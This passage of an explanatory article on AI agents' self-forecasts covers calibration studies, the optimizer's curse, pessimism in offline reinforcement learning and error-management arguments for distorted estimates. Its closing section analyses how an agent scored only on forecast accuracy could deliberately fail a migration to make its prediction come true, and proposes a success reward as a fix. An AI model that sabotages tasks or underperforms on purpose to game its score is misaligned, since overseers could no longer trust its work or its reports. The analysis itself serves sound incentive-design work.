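| Claude Opus 4.5, 27 percent | Before the work | 37 points | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | Ordinary review | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | Bug search | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, GPT's average forecast was 73 percent, about twice its success rate. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99 percent, leaving almost no room to rank one task above another. Every Brier score in the experiment was worse than the score the model would have got by always forecasting its own success rate. Claude's best score was 0.26, for example, while a constant forecast of 27 percent, its success rate, would have scored 0.20.

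Reading the finished patch did not help the agents tell good patches from bad ones. All three agents' forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC before they started work than after an ordinary review, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82 percent after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

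Average forecasts fell during the work. Claude's fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter point, when it was underconfident by 10 points. Calibrating those late forecasts would have meant raising them. Forecasts also fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a company that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

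### What the bug search changed

The bug search reduced overconfidence in all three models by 13 to 15 points. The prompt may have lowered every forecast by a similar amount, or it may have lowered forecasts for bad patches more than for good ones. Only the second effect would give the company new information about which patches to trust.

Kaddour and colleagues separated correction from added caution by comparing how far forecasts fell for patches that worked and patches that didn't. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount for both, 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found some real faults. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85 percent chance of working, while the agent searching for bugs gave it 25 percent because it noticed that a later step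 would still drop the new field. With so few successes in the sample (22 for Gemini), though, the difference was not statistically significant for either Gemini or Claude.

*Recalibration*, which uses past results to translate stated chances into success rates, can produce a uniform fall like GPT's more cheaply. The researchers used Platt scaling, a common method that fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, one that moves all the forecasts up or down and one that spreads them out or pulls them together. It reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search reduced it to 0.30. The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per task against $0.23.

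The error of 0.01 is probably an underestimate. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually show an error of several percentage points on 100 new tasks by chance, so a curve that does better has most likely been fitted to the tasks it was tested on. Since GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, recalibration would also move most of its forecasts close to 35 percent. The forecasts would then match how often GPT succeeds, but they would be little help in deciding which patches to check.

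Kaddour and colleagues also tried a seemingly cautious rule, taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but only because both forecasts were too high. The higher forecast was better for ranking tasks by likelihood of success, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.57 for GPT and 0.65 against 0.54 for Claude. For an underconfident agent, taking the lower forecast would have made calibration worse as well.

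### Training an agent on its final results

Recalibration changes forecasts after the agent has made them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. The agent attempted each household task six times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and at every step it stated its chance of eventually completing the task. After each attempt, the training method scored the forecast from every step against the final result, mostly with the Brier score, and combined this with a reward for success.

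Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Its average forecast fell by more than 30 points. This drop was a correction, because failed attempts run longer and so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful ones. Even after training, the agent's average forecast was still too high.

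A constant forecast of 5.7 percent would have had a Brier score of about 0.054, hardly worse than the trained agents' 0.044 to 0.054. The first three steps are better evidence of how well the agents distinguish successes from failures, because the length of an attempt does not yet help predict its outcome. At those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while an agent trained only to state its forecasts in the right format reached 0.71. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest forecasts, the success rate rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

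The agent had mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no clear improvement. Only 7 to 13 tasks allowed a direct before-and-after comparison, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts.

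### Why the option that looks best disappoints

An agent often compares several plans and forecasts the result of the one it likes best. Even if its estimates are right on average, its forecast for the chosen plan will usually be too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction.

Suppose a company can use any of three migration tools, each of which would take 60 minutes. The agent's estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the agent picks the tool with the shortest estimate, that estimate will average 51.5 minutes, because the agent tends to pick a tool whose time it has underestimated. The migration will then take an average of 8.5 minutes longer than forecast. With 30 equally good tools, it would take about 20 minutes longer on average.

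The effect is smaller if one tool is clearly better, since the agent will usually pick that tool for good reason. If the tools really take 50, 60 and 70 minutes, the agent picks the fastest 73 percent of the time, and the task takes an average of 5.4 minutes longer than it forecast. Smith and Winkler's original figures would have given only 2.2 minutes, but they published a correction in 2007 after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to an error, which they traced to their simulation.

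As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a choice can be good even when the forecast that comes with it is too optimistic. The effect is therefore no reason to avoid the tool with the shortest estimate, but it is a mistake to take that estimate at face value when setting the length of the maintenance window or deciding whether to migrate at all.

Smith and Winkler correct the estimates with Bayes' rule, which combines each one with what was known beforehand. Suppose experience shows that tools of this kind average m minutes, with a standard deviation of τ between tools, and that an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

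m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. If m is 60 and both standard deviations are 10, w is one half, so an estimate of 45 minutes becomes 52.5, one of 58 becomes 59, and one of 70 becomes 65. The agent still picks the first tool but uses 52.5 minutes instead of 45 when reserving time.

This removes the disappointment because the corrected figure is the average true duration of all tools with the same estimate. Among tools estimated at 45 minutes, that average is 52.5 minutes. The original estimates are unbiased in the sense that repeated estimates of any one tool would average to its true duration, but the agent doesn't know the true durations when it chooses. Since it chooses using only the estimates, the corrected figure remains right on average for whichever tool it picks. The correction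 needs no separate adjustment for the number of tools, because a longer list produces more extreme estimates and the formula pulls those back further.

The correction can also change which tool the agent should choose when some tools have been tested more than others. Suppose the agent has tried one tool once and estimates that it will take 45 minutes, with an error of 20. It has tested another thoroughly and estimates 52 minutes, with an error of 5. The corrected estimates are 57 and 53.6 minutes, so the agent should prefer the well-tested tool. Although this resembles caution about the unknown, the same formula can also lower the estimate for a poorly tested tool. If the first tool's estimate had been 75 minutes, the correction would have lowered it to 63.

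The correction depends on prior knowledge that may be wrong, a common objection that readers raised in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the agent believed that such tools average 80 minutes, it would raise an estimate of 45 minutes to 62.5. Records of earlier migrations can supply a reasonable prior, and the calibration test can reveal a bad one. If chosen tools keep finishing well ahead of their corrected forecasts, the agent has overcorrected.

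### The same effect in self-improving models

The optimizer's curse already affects language models that improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. They then checked the results on 600 other questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting.

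Within a single round, a correction like Smith and Winkler's worked well. With 16 test questions, the winning version's average lead over its rivals was 5.0 points too high. Hu and Tang estimated from the scores how much of the lead was noise and shrank it accordingly, which reduced the error to 0.6 points.

Errors built up over each run because the models reused the same questions. After 20 rounds, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Shrinking every gain removed the overstatement on average, but in particular settings the result could still be 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high. A simpler remedy was to test the first and latest versions on 64 questions not used in the selection, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

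Hu and Tang also tried adding caution to the decision itself, using stricter rules for accepting rewrites. None of these rules reliably improved the final result. A standard significance test, which accepted a rewrite only on strong evidence, gave up 7 points of real improvement in one setting and 12 in another. Correcting the reported gains made them more accurate, while requiring more evidence mainly meant rejecting good rewrites.

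Checking a forecast against fresh data doesn't help if the check shares the forecast's error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy brings any gain, but models fitted to separate samples all predict a gain because they share the same error. A company that checks an agent's chosen plan with a second copy of the agent runs a similar risk. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, for 87 percent of tasks, all three models agreed before the work on whether a patch would succeed. Only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right.

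### Corrections that go too far

A company might adjust its new forecasts by the average error in its past ones. Planners call this reference class forecasting, and the British government uses it for large transport projects. Antler and Bachi (2024), in *Naive Calibration*, show that it makes forecasts too pessimistic when the records include only projects that went ahead.

In a version of their example, a project costs 0.4 and brings in revenue between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager's estimate of the revenue is right 60 percent of the time and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Over all projects, the estimates are unbiased. At first, the manager accepts every project with an estimate above 0.4. Many of the random estimates that pass are too high, so accepted projects bring in, on average, 0.08 less than estimated.

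The manager concludes that the estimates are biased and subtracts 0.08 from each, so a project now needs an original estimate of at least 0.48 to pass. The projects that pass this higher threshold have higher estimates and a larger average shortfall, 0.096, so the manager raises the threshold again. The process settles at a threshold of 0.5 and a supposed bias of 0.1.

If the manager fully understood how the estimates arise, they would accept any project with an estimate above 0.33, because a low estimate, like a high one, is often just noise. Instead, the manager rejects every project with an estimate between 0.33 and 0.5, though these projects are worth doing on average. The manager can't discover this mistake from the records, because rejected projects leave no results.

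An agent that starts only the migrations that look promising, and learns only from those, could get stuck in the same way, even though it is trying to correct an error and its average forecast for accepted tasks matches the results. One remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each forecast level instead of applying one average correction to all of them. Another is to try a few rejected tasks, on a copy of the database if possible, so that the records include them.

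### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of past actions, such as hospital files or driving logs. It estimates the value of each action (the total reward that should follow) and picks the action with the highest estimate. This makes it prone to the optimizer's curse, and the errors are largest for actions that seldom or never appear in the record.

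The established remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty.

*A Tutorial* (2025) describes two early versions of the idea. Clipped double Q-learning (2018) uses the lower of two estimates, and Conservative Q-learning (2020) trains the estimates themselves to stay low. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several groups arrived at the general principle at about the same time.

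Pessimism and Bayesian correction can lead to different choices. Suppose tool A has succeeded in 70 of 100 recorded migrations and tool B in both of its two. A pessimist who subtracts one divided by the square root of the number of records from each success rate scores A at 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and B at 1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29, and chooses A. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every success rate equally likely estimates 70 percent for A and 75 percent for B, and chooses B. If earlier tools had mostly succeeded about 65 percent of the time, and the Bayesian gave that experience as much weight as 20 migrations, the estimates would be 69 percent for A and 68 percent for B. The Bayesian would then choose A because of evidence about similar tools, not because of a dislike of uncertainty.

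The pessimist's 29 percent for tool B would fail the calibration test under either prior. Its purpose is to provide a guarantee. If no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty, then

true value of the chosen action ≥ its pessimistic value ≥ pessimistic value of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2 × the best action's penalty.

So the program loses at most twice the penalty of the best action, however little it knows about the others. If tool A is best, for example, the program can't lose more than 20 points by choosing pessimistically. Without the penalty, one badly overestimated action could ruin the result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the benefit as the ability to compete with any strategy that the data cover well, even when the data cover other strategies badly.

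When a program can try things out, designers often raise the values of poorly known actions instead of lowering them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this encourages the program to explore those actions. The same action with the same record can thus get a low value when the program can't experiment and a high value when it can. Both values are meant for choosing actions, not for estimating what will happen, so an agent that reported either one as its chance of success would mislead people.

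In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that, for simple problems with a fixed list of actions, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all optimal by the usual worst-case standard. To justify pessimism, they had to add a further standard, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value.

### How much pessimism is too much?

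Recent work focuses more on the drawbacks of pessimism. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns against very low estimates because the possible loss grows with the gap between the estimate and the true value. A large penalty on every action therefore weakens the guarantee meant to justify the penalty.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. In the recorded data, the first pays out half the time and the second has never been played. A program with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays the first machine for all 100 rounds, even if the second nearly always pays. The paper's Bayesian program has no penalty, and it tries the second machine for a while before settling on whichever seems better. If it needed ten tries to find out, then compared with playing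 only the first machine, it would lose about 3 payouts on average when the second pays 20 percent of the time and gain about 40 when it pays 90 percent.

In harder tests with simulated robots, Ni and colleagues' program set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best pessimistic methods had higher averages on all four groups of tests. The program did comparatively well where the recorded behaviour was poor and imitating it was of little use, and badly where the recorded behaviour was decent but narrow.

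The researchers also added penalties of different sizes to their own program. Its average score on 12 walking and running tasks was 80.1 without a penalty and 80.4 with a modest one, but it fell to 73.1 with a penalty five times as large and to 57.4 with one 25 times as large. On one task, however, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The right amount of pessimism seems to vary widely, even between tasks that look alike.

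A program can be cautious without penalizing uncertain values. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, criticize excessive pessimism for improving robustness but weakening generalization, and report better results than leading methods without such a penalty. Their program still limits how far its behaviour can move from a reference strategy. Ni and colleagues' program stops simulating the future once its predictions become too uncertain. In both cases the designers left the value estimates alone and restricted how the program uses them, much as a company can keep an 80 percent forecast and raise the threshold for acting.

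The slot-machine result also depends on the program having many rounds to use what it learns. An agent that can rehearse on a copy of the database is in a similar position, so a little-known tool may be worth trying there. But if the agent has only one live migration to run, it gains nothing from learning afterwards that the other tool was better.

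## When a distorted estimate serves a limited agent better

A company that can set its agent's action threshold has no need to distort the agent's estimates. But some agents pass their numbers to a system with a threshold that nobody can change. Evolutionary psychologists have made a similar argument about people and animals: a creature that can't adjust its decisions to the stakes may be safer with a false belief. For an AI agent, the argument runs as follows:

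1. One kind of error costs more than the other.
2. The agent can't fully adjust its decision rule to allow for this.
3. It can adjust its estimates.
4. A distorted estimate can therefore lead to better choices than the best estimate would.

### The database agent with a fixed threshold

Suppose a downstream program starts every live migration to which the agent gives more than a 50 percent chance of success, although the right threshold is still 90 percent. The company has 100 migrations to consider, and the agent's best estimate is 80 percent for 50 of them and 95 percent for the other 50.

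If the agent passes on its best estimates, the program starts all 100 migrations and the company loses 25 units on average. If the agent divides the odds by nine, the program receives estimates of 31 and 68 percent, starts only the half more likely to succeed, and the company gains 25. The argument therefore works in this case, and the distortion is worth 50 units.

The costs here are clearly unequal, but it is harder to show that the decision rule can't change. The threshold may be a setting that an engineer could correct in a minute. If a supplier controls the program and refuses to change it, the company can still add a few lines of code between the agent and the program to convert 80 percent to 31 percent, leaving the agent's own estimate at 80 percent. The agent has to distort its own estimate only if nobody can adjust the number anywhere between the estimate and the action.

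The agent also needs to distort its estimates by the right amount, which depends on the stakes. Suppose it subtracts 40 points from every estimate. The program will start live migrations only if the agent's best estimate is above 90 percent, as it should. But it will also turn down worthwhile rehearsals with an 80 percent chance of success. And if a failure would lose 99 times what a success gains, the program will start a migration with a 92 percent chance of success, even though the right threshold is 99 percent.

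An agent that knows the stakes could simply calculate the right decision. Robert Kurzban's *Mice Managing Mistakes* (2012) compares two mice that see cheese across a trench. The first estimates its chance of clearing the trench, weighs the cheese against the fall, and jumps if the expected value is positive. The second makes the same calculation, but then replaces its estimate with a false one and jumps if that figure is above 50 percent. Both mice make the same decisions about the cheese. But if the cheese was small, the second mouse now underestimates its chance of clearing the trench, so it may choose a worse escape route when a cat appears.

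The database agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the old server starts to overheat, and the agent must choose between migrating at once, which has an 80 percent chance of success, and attempting a repair, which has a 60 percent chance. If it has stored 31 percent as its estimate for the migration, it will choose the repair.

### Error management theory

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed *error management theory* in 2000 to explain why some human judgements err consistently in one direction. According to the theory, if one of two errors was regularly worse for our ancestors' survival and reproduction, natural selection favoured minds that made the other error more often. Haselton and Buss argued, for example, that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missed opportunities reduced the number of children ancestral men had more than rejections did.

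In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle extended the theory to many other biases. People judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them extra time to prepare. In another example, an animal lives among nine sticks for every snake. If retreating from a stick does 1 unit of harm and overlooking a snake does 50, the animal should retreat whenever the chance of a snake is above about 2 percent.

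Engineers follow the same principle when they make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast, because missing a fire would be far worse. But a smoke alarm has only a threshold and doesn't separately estimate the chance of fire. If the manufacturer added a display showing that chance, it would have no reason to make the display read too high.

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By this definition, an animal that runs from a stick believes the stick is a snake, even if its brain puts the chance at 3 percent. The definition covers both an exaggerated estimate and a low threshold for running, although the two have different consequences for an agent that uses its estimate more than once.

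### Why cautious behaviour does not show biased belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object to this definition. They call a belief biased in the relevant sense only if it departs systematically from what Bayes' rule would give on the available evidence. They then calculate how likely a danger must seem before someone will reliably avoid it, when ignoring a real danger and avoiding a harmless situation do unequal harm.

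Let z be the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the other. If people nearly always choose the option with the higher expected payoff, they will avoid the worse error once they give the danger a probability above

1 / (1 + z).

For the migration, z is 9, so the minimum is a 10 percent chance of failure, which matches the 90 percent action threshold.

Real choices are noisier, and McKay and Efferson allow for this by assuming that people choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger. To avoid the worse error with a probability of at least T, someone must give the danger a probability above

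[1 / (1 + z)] × [1 + (1/k) ln(T / (1 − T))],

where k measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. The table gives this minimum belief for several cost ratios. For the noisy choices, T is 0.9 and k is 3, the values McKay and Efferson use in their own illustration.

| Cost ratio z | Minimum belief, almost no noise | Minimum belief, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 87 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 58 percent |
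| 9 | 10 percent | 17 percent |
| 20 | 5 percent | 8 percent |

The minimum belief falls fastest when the cost ratio is low. With almost no noise, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the minimum belief by 17 points, while raising it from 9 to 20 lowers it by only 5. So an agent with accurate beliefs can behave very cautiously even when the stakes are fairly ordinary. If the database agent declines 100 migrations that each have an 80 percent chance of success, about 80 would have worked. An engineer might conclude that the agent is pessimistic, even though its estimates were exactly right.

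The same behaviour could have several other causes. The agent might overestimate the chance of failure, overestimate the damage, or wrongly suspect that it is working on the live database rather than a copy. McKay and Efferson show that any mixture of such beliefs can produce the same choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which beliefs caused them. Economists had the same problem with published forecasts.

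If people can form accurate beliefs, the ordinary theory of choice under risk already explains their caution. McKay and Efferson therefore argue that error management theory adds a new claim only if something prevents people from doing so, perhaps because the necessary brain circuits would use too much energy.

Suppose the agent reserves enough time for the migration to cover the 90th percentile of its forecast, and overruns are nine times as bad as idle time. If it correctly believes that migrations average 60 minutes, its expected loss is 26 units. The loss rises to 31 if it believes the average is 70 minutes, and to 34 if it believes the average is 50. An agent that can't avoid being ten minutes off should therefore overestimate the duration, though an accurate belief would be better than either error.

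If the agent instead has to reserve exactly the duration it expects, with no added margin, a distorted estimate can serve it better than an accurate one. The accurate estimate of 60 minutes has an expected loss of 60 units, while an estimate of 70 minutes has an expected loss of 33 and an estimate of 79 minutes has an expected loss of 26.

### Could a false belief have evolved anyway?

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, argue that natural selection could usually have produced careful behaviour without false beliefs. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that no car is coming. If they had to bet their lives either way, they would bet on there being no car, but they still look because looking takes a second and being wrong could kill them.

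The philosopher Keith Frankish, in *Adaptive misbelief or judicious pragmatic acceptance?*, distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means choosing to treat it as true for certain purposes. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, without believing it. Similarly, an agent could treat the migration as a likely failure when deciding whether to start, and use its estimate of 80 percent for everything else. Frankish also proposes offering larger rewards for accuracy to see whether the stated belief changes, a test that would suit AI agents. If it does change, the person probably accepted the claim for practical reasons without believing it.

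Haselton and Buss replied in the same journal that natural selection may have used false beliefs even if it didn't need to. They pointed out that dogs cool themselves by panting, but this is no evidence that humans lack sweat glands. They suggested that an exaggerated belief in a woman's interest could motivate a man to approach her, reduce his fear of rejection, and make him confident enough to win her over. McKay and Dennett answered that a bold policy would motivate him just as well, but they found the suggestion about confidence more promising, because in that case the false belief helps him win her over.

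Haselton and Buss's reply is good when applied to people, since only evidence can settle how human minds evolved. It is weaker for a software agent, because the designer can choose the careful policy.

### Changing the stakes and changing the belief

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested both explanations in one experiment, reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. They recruited 670 people in Zurich for 20 sessions and collected 3,365 guesses in 100 sequences. In each sequence, a die roll set a hidden colour, red with probability one third and blue otherwise. Each participant guessed the colour after receiving a private hint that was right 60 percent of the time.

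In some sessions, a right guess gained 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the colour. In others, both amounts doubled to 6 francs when the colour was red. The higher stakes raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent.

Accurate beliefs can explain most of this change. The chance of red is 43 percent after a red hint and 25 percent after a blue one. With equal stakes, red is worth guessing only above 50 percent, so someone relying on the hint alone should never guess it. With the unequal stakes, the threshold falls to 33 percent, so the same person should guess red after every red hint, or about 47 percent of the time. Participants guessed red more often than these rates in both conditions, but their increase of 42 points was close to the calculated 47.

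The researchers also tried to bias beliefs without changing the payoffs. Some theorists think people evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events because overlooking an enemy was so dangerous. So in some sessions, the instructions described the payments for red as rewards and punishments ("we will punish you") instead of neutral rises and falls in income. This wording had no detectable effect on the guesses.

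This is weak evidence against biased beliefs, because a change of wording may be too mild to trigger such a bias, as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured choices without asking participants how likely they thought red was. The result for the stakes is much stronger and agrees with McKay and Efferson's calculation that even a cost ratio of 2 can change behaviour a great deal.

### When a second fault makes up for the first

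A false belief can also help an agent that has another fault. In *The benefits of being misinformed*, Roel and Staab (2021) study decision-makers who may start with a wrong belief, misread new information, or both. Either fault alone makes them worse off, but someone with both can do better than someone with only one.

In a version of their example, a patient has a 55 percent chance of having an infection. Immediate treatment is worth 5 if the patient is infected and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 2.75 on average. The patient can also take a test that is right 75 percent of the time. After the test, the right choice is worth 4 because of the delay and the wrong choice is worth nothing, so testing is worth 3 on average.

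| Patient | Choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | Takes the test | 3.00 |
| Wrongly believes the chance of infection is 65 percent | Starts treatment | 2.75 |
| Misreads results, so that only 60 percent lead to the right choice | Takes the test | 2.40 |
| Has both faults | Starts treatment | 2.75 |

The wrong belief helps the patient who misreads results because it leads to immediate treatment, which doesn't depend on reading the test. A patient who knew about the misreading would see that the test was worth only 2.40 and start treatment even without the wrong belief. Roel and Staab find that combining the two faults can help only people who are unaware of them.

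A company that discovers its agent misreads rehearsal results should therefore fix the misreading or tell the agent about it. Either would do at least as much good as giving the agent a false belief. The company should also be careful about fixing one fault at a time, because in the example, correcting the patient's belief but not the misreading lowers the average value from 2.75 to 2.40.

### When confidence improves performance

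Confidence sometimes affects whether people succeed. In 2004, the economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite argued for optimism on these grounds. As Roel and Staab summarize the argument, forgetting past failures can make people better off because it counteracts their fear of failing.

This argument differs from error management. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, points out that if a possible gain is large enough to justify an attempt, a realistic estimate will justify it too. Suppose someone believes they have a 40 percent chance of success when the true chance is 20 percent. If trying is the right choice at 20 percent, they didn't need the error to choose it, though it may make acting easier. But if optimism makes them persist longer, it may raise their actual chance of success above 20 percent.

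Suppose a human engineer carries out the migration by hand and makes fewer slips when she feels confident. Her chance of success is 0.32 + 0.6 × c, where c is the chance she believes she has. If she believes her chance is 80 percent, she succeeds 80 percent of the time, and starting the migration loses 1 unit on average. If she feels certain, she succeeds 92 percent of the time, and starting gains 0.2 units on average. The best belief is now certainty, which is 8 points above her actual chance of success, even though a failure still loses nine times what a success gains.

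Her certainty is useful only once she has decided to start. On a harder migration, her chance of success might be 0.12 + 0.6 × c, or 72 percent at most. Starting would lose 1.8 units on average, but an engineer who always felt certain would start anyway. She needs an accurate estimate when deciding whether to start and an optimistic one when working, and most people would find it hard to hold both.

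A designer can more easily separate the forecast from the work, by having one copy of a model forecast success and another do the work without receiving the forecast. An engineer could test whether confidence improves a language model's work at all by running the same tasks with different chances of success stated in the instructions. If the benefit comes from persistence, the engineer can set the number of retries directly. But an agent that persists after an error in a live migration may destroy data that a less confident agent would have saved.

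### Which limits can a designer remove?

In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues give the fullest defence of biased beliefs. They argue that careful policies require information and calculation that animals often can't manage, and they cite a model in which overconfident competitors decide as well as fully informed ones with much less information. They list six limits that could have led evolution to favour biased beliefs. The table compares these with the limits of a software agent.

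| Limit in animals | Does a software agent have it? | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Little information about chances and costs | Often | Supply the cost ratio, or a rough guess |
| Difficulty processing several quantities at once | Language models often combine probabilities and costs badly | Make the comparison in ordinary code |
| An accurate system uses more energy | Hardly, as the comparison takes one line of code | Nothing |
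| No time to calculate | Only when forming the estimate is slow | Set a default action for when time runs out |
| Evolution must build on existing parts | Sometimes, if a supplier's program is closed | Convert the number on its way to the program |
| Evolution can't pass through worse designs to reach a better one | Possibly, if the agent learns by trial and error | Score the estimates as well as the decisions |

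Missing information is the most serious of these limits, but distorting the estimate doesn't remove it, because the right amount of distortion depends on the same unknown losses.

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about the right number of contracts because its high threshold for accepting them offset its inflated forecasts. Training that rewarded only profit would have created little incentive to correct either fault. Scoring the forecasts separately with a proper scoring rule would reward the model for making them accurate.

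The designer may be unable to change some fixed thresholds. For example, a hospital or factory might have to get a certified controller approved again before adding any code to it. If the controller accepts only one number and always acts when that number is above 50 percent, sending it a lowered number could be the best option until the approval comes through. The agent can still keep its best estimate for other purposes.

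### What distorted estimates do to later learning

An agent that stores a distorted estimate may distort it again each time it learns something. Suppose the agent starts with odds of success of 4 to 1 and completes five rehearsals, each of which doubles the odds. The odds should now be 128 to 1, or a probability of about 99 percent. If the agent divides the odds by nine only once, when it sends its estimate to the downstream program, the program receives 93 percent and starts the migration. If the agent instead divides the odds by nine after every rehearsal and saves the result, its estimate falls with each success and ends at 0.2 percent.

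Learning also suffers if the agent distorts the evidence itself. Efferson and colleagues modelled people who sometimes unknowingly misread signals in favour of one conclusion. Their beliefs often still moved towards the truth, and moved consistently away from it only if the bias was strong enough. The noisier people expected the signals to be, the less bias this took.

Suppose a sound migration tool passes 60 percent of its tests and a faulty one passes 40 percent. An agent tests a sound tool but misreads one pass in ten as a failure, so 54 percent of the results look like passes. The agent will eventually conclude that the tool is sound, but it will need about two and a half times as many tests as it would if it read every result correctly. If it misreads one pass in four, only 45 percent of the results look like passes, and it will become more and more certain that the tool is faulty. With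 clearer tests, which a sound tool passes 90 percent of the time and a faulty one 10 percent, the agent would have to misread more than four passes in nine to reach the wrong conclusion.

The system that receives a distorted number may also learn to correct for it. McKay and Dennett describe experiments in which people wore lenses that distorted their view or turned it upside down. At first they could hardly function, but they adapted within days. McKay and Dennett conclude that a systematic falsehood keeps its effect only if the receiver can't track how reliable its source is or can't adjust. The downstream program with the fixed threshold is such a receiver, but its supplier could release an update that recalibrates forecasts using the results of rehearsals. The program would then learn that tasks forecast at 31 percent succeed 80 percent of the time, and it would start the migrations that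 the distortion was supposed to prevent.

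## Incentives when the forecaster controls the outcome

An agent that forecasts whether a migration will succeed usually also carries it out, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can influence the outcome. Even under a proper scoring rule, it may score better by changing the outcome than by forecasting well. The agent may also care what people do with its forecasts, and they may learn to distrust them.

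### Failing on purpose

Suppose an agent that tries to complete a migration succeeds 80 percent of the time, and its designer rewards it only for a low Brier score. If it tries and forecasts 80 percent, its expected penalty is 0.16. If it forecasts certain failure and then breaks the migration on purpose, its penalty is zero. Forecasting certain success would also earn a zero penalty if the migration succeeded, but the agent can only guarantee failure. Its forecasts of failure would be perfectly calibrated, so an evaluator who checked only forecasts would prefer it to an honest agent.

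The designer can fix this by adding a reward k for success. If p is the agent's chance of success with full effort, honest work has an expected reward of

kp − p(1 − p),

and deliberate failure has a reward of 0. Honest work is at least as good when k ≥ 1 − p. A reward of 0.2 is enough for the 80 percent migration, while a task with a 5 percent chance of success needs 0.95. A reward of 1 is enough for every task.

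| Chance of success with full effort | Honest work, k = 0 | Honest work, k = 0.5 | Honest work, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When k is 0.5, the agent does best by trying on tasks where it has a better than even chance of success and deliberately failing the rest. The deliberate failures would be hard to notice, since people expect failures on hard tasks.

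When k is 1, the expected reward for trying and forecasting honestly simplifies to p², so any increase in the chance of success raises it. But on a task with a 5 percent chance of success, the expected reward for trying is only 0.0025 higher than for giving up, and even a slight penalty for effort could outweigh that. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, notes that this reward may make training less stable because an agent that forecasts no chance of success earns the same whether it succeeds or fails. One remedy it tests is counting only a third of the Brier penalty, which raises the expected gain from trying at 5 percent from 0.0025 to about 0.034.

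### What happens in training

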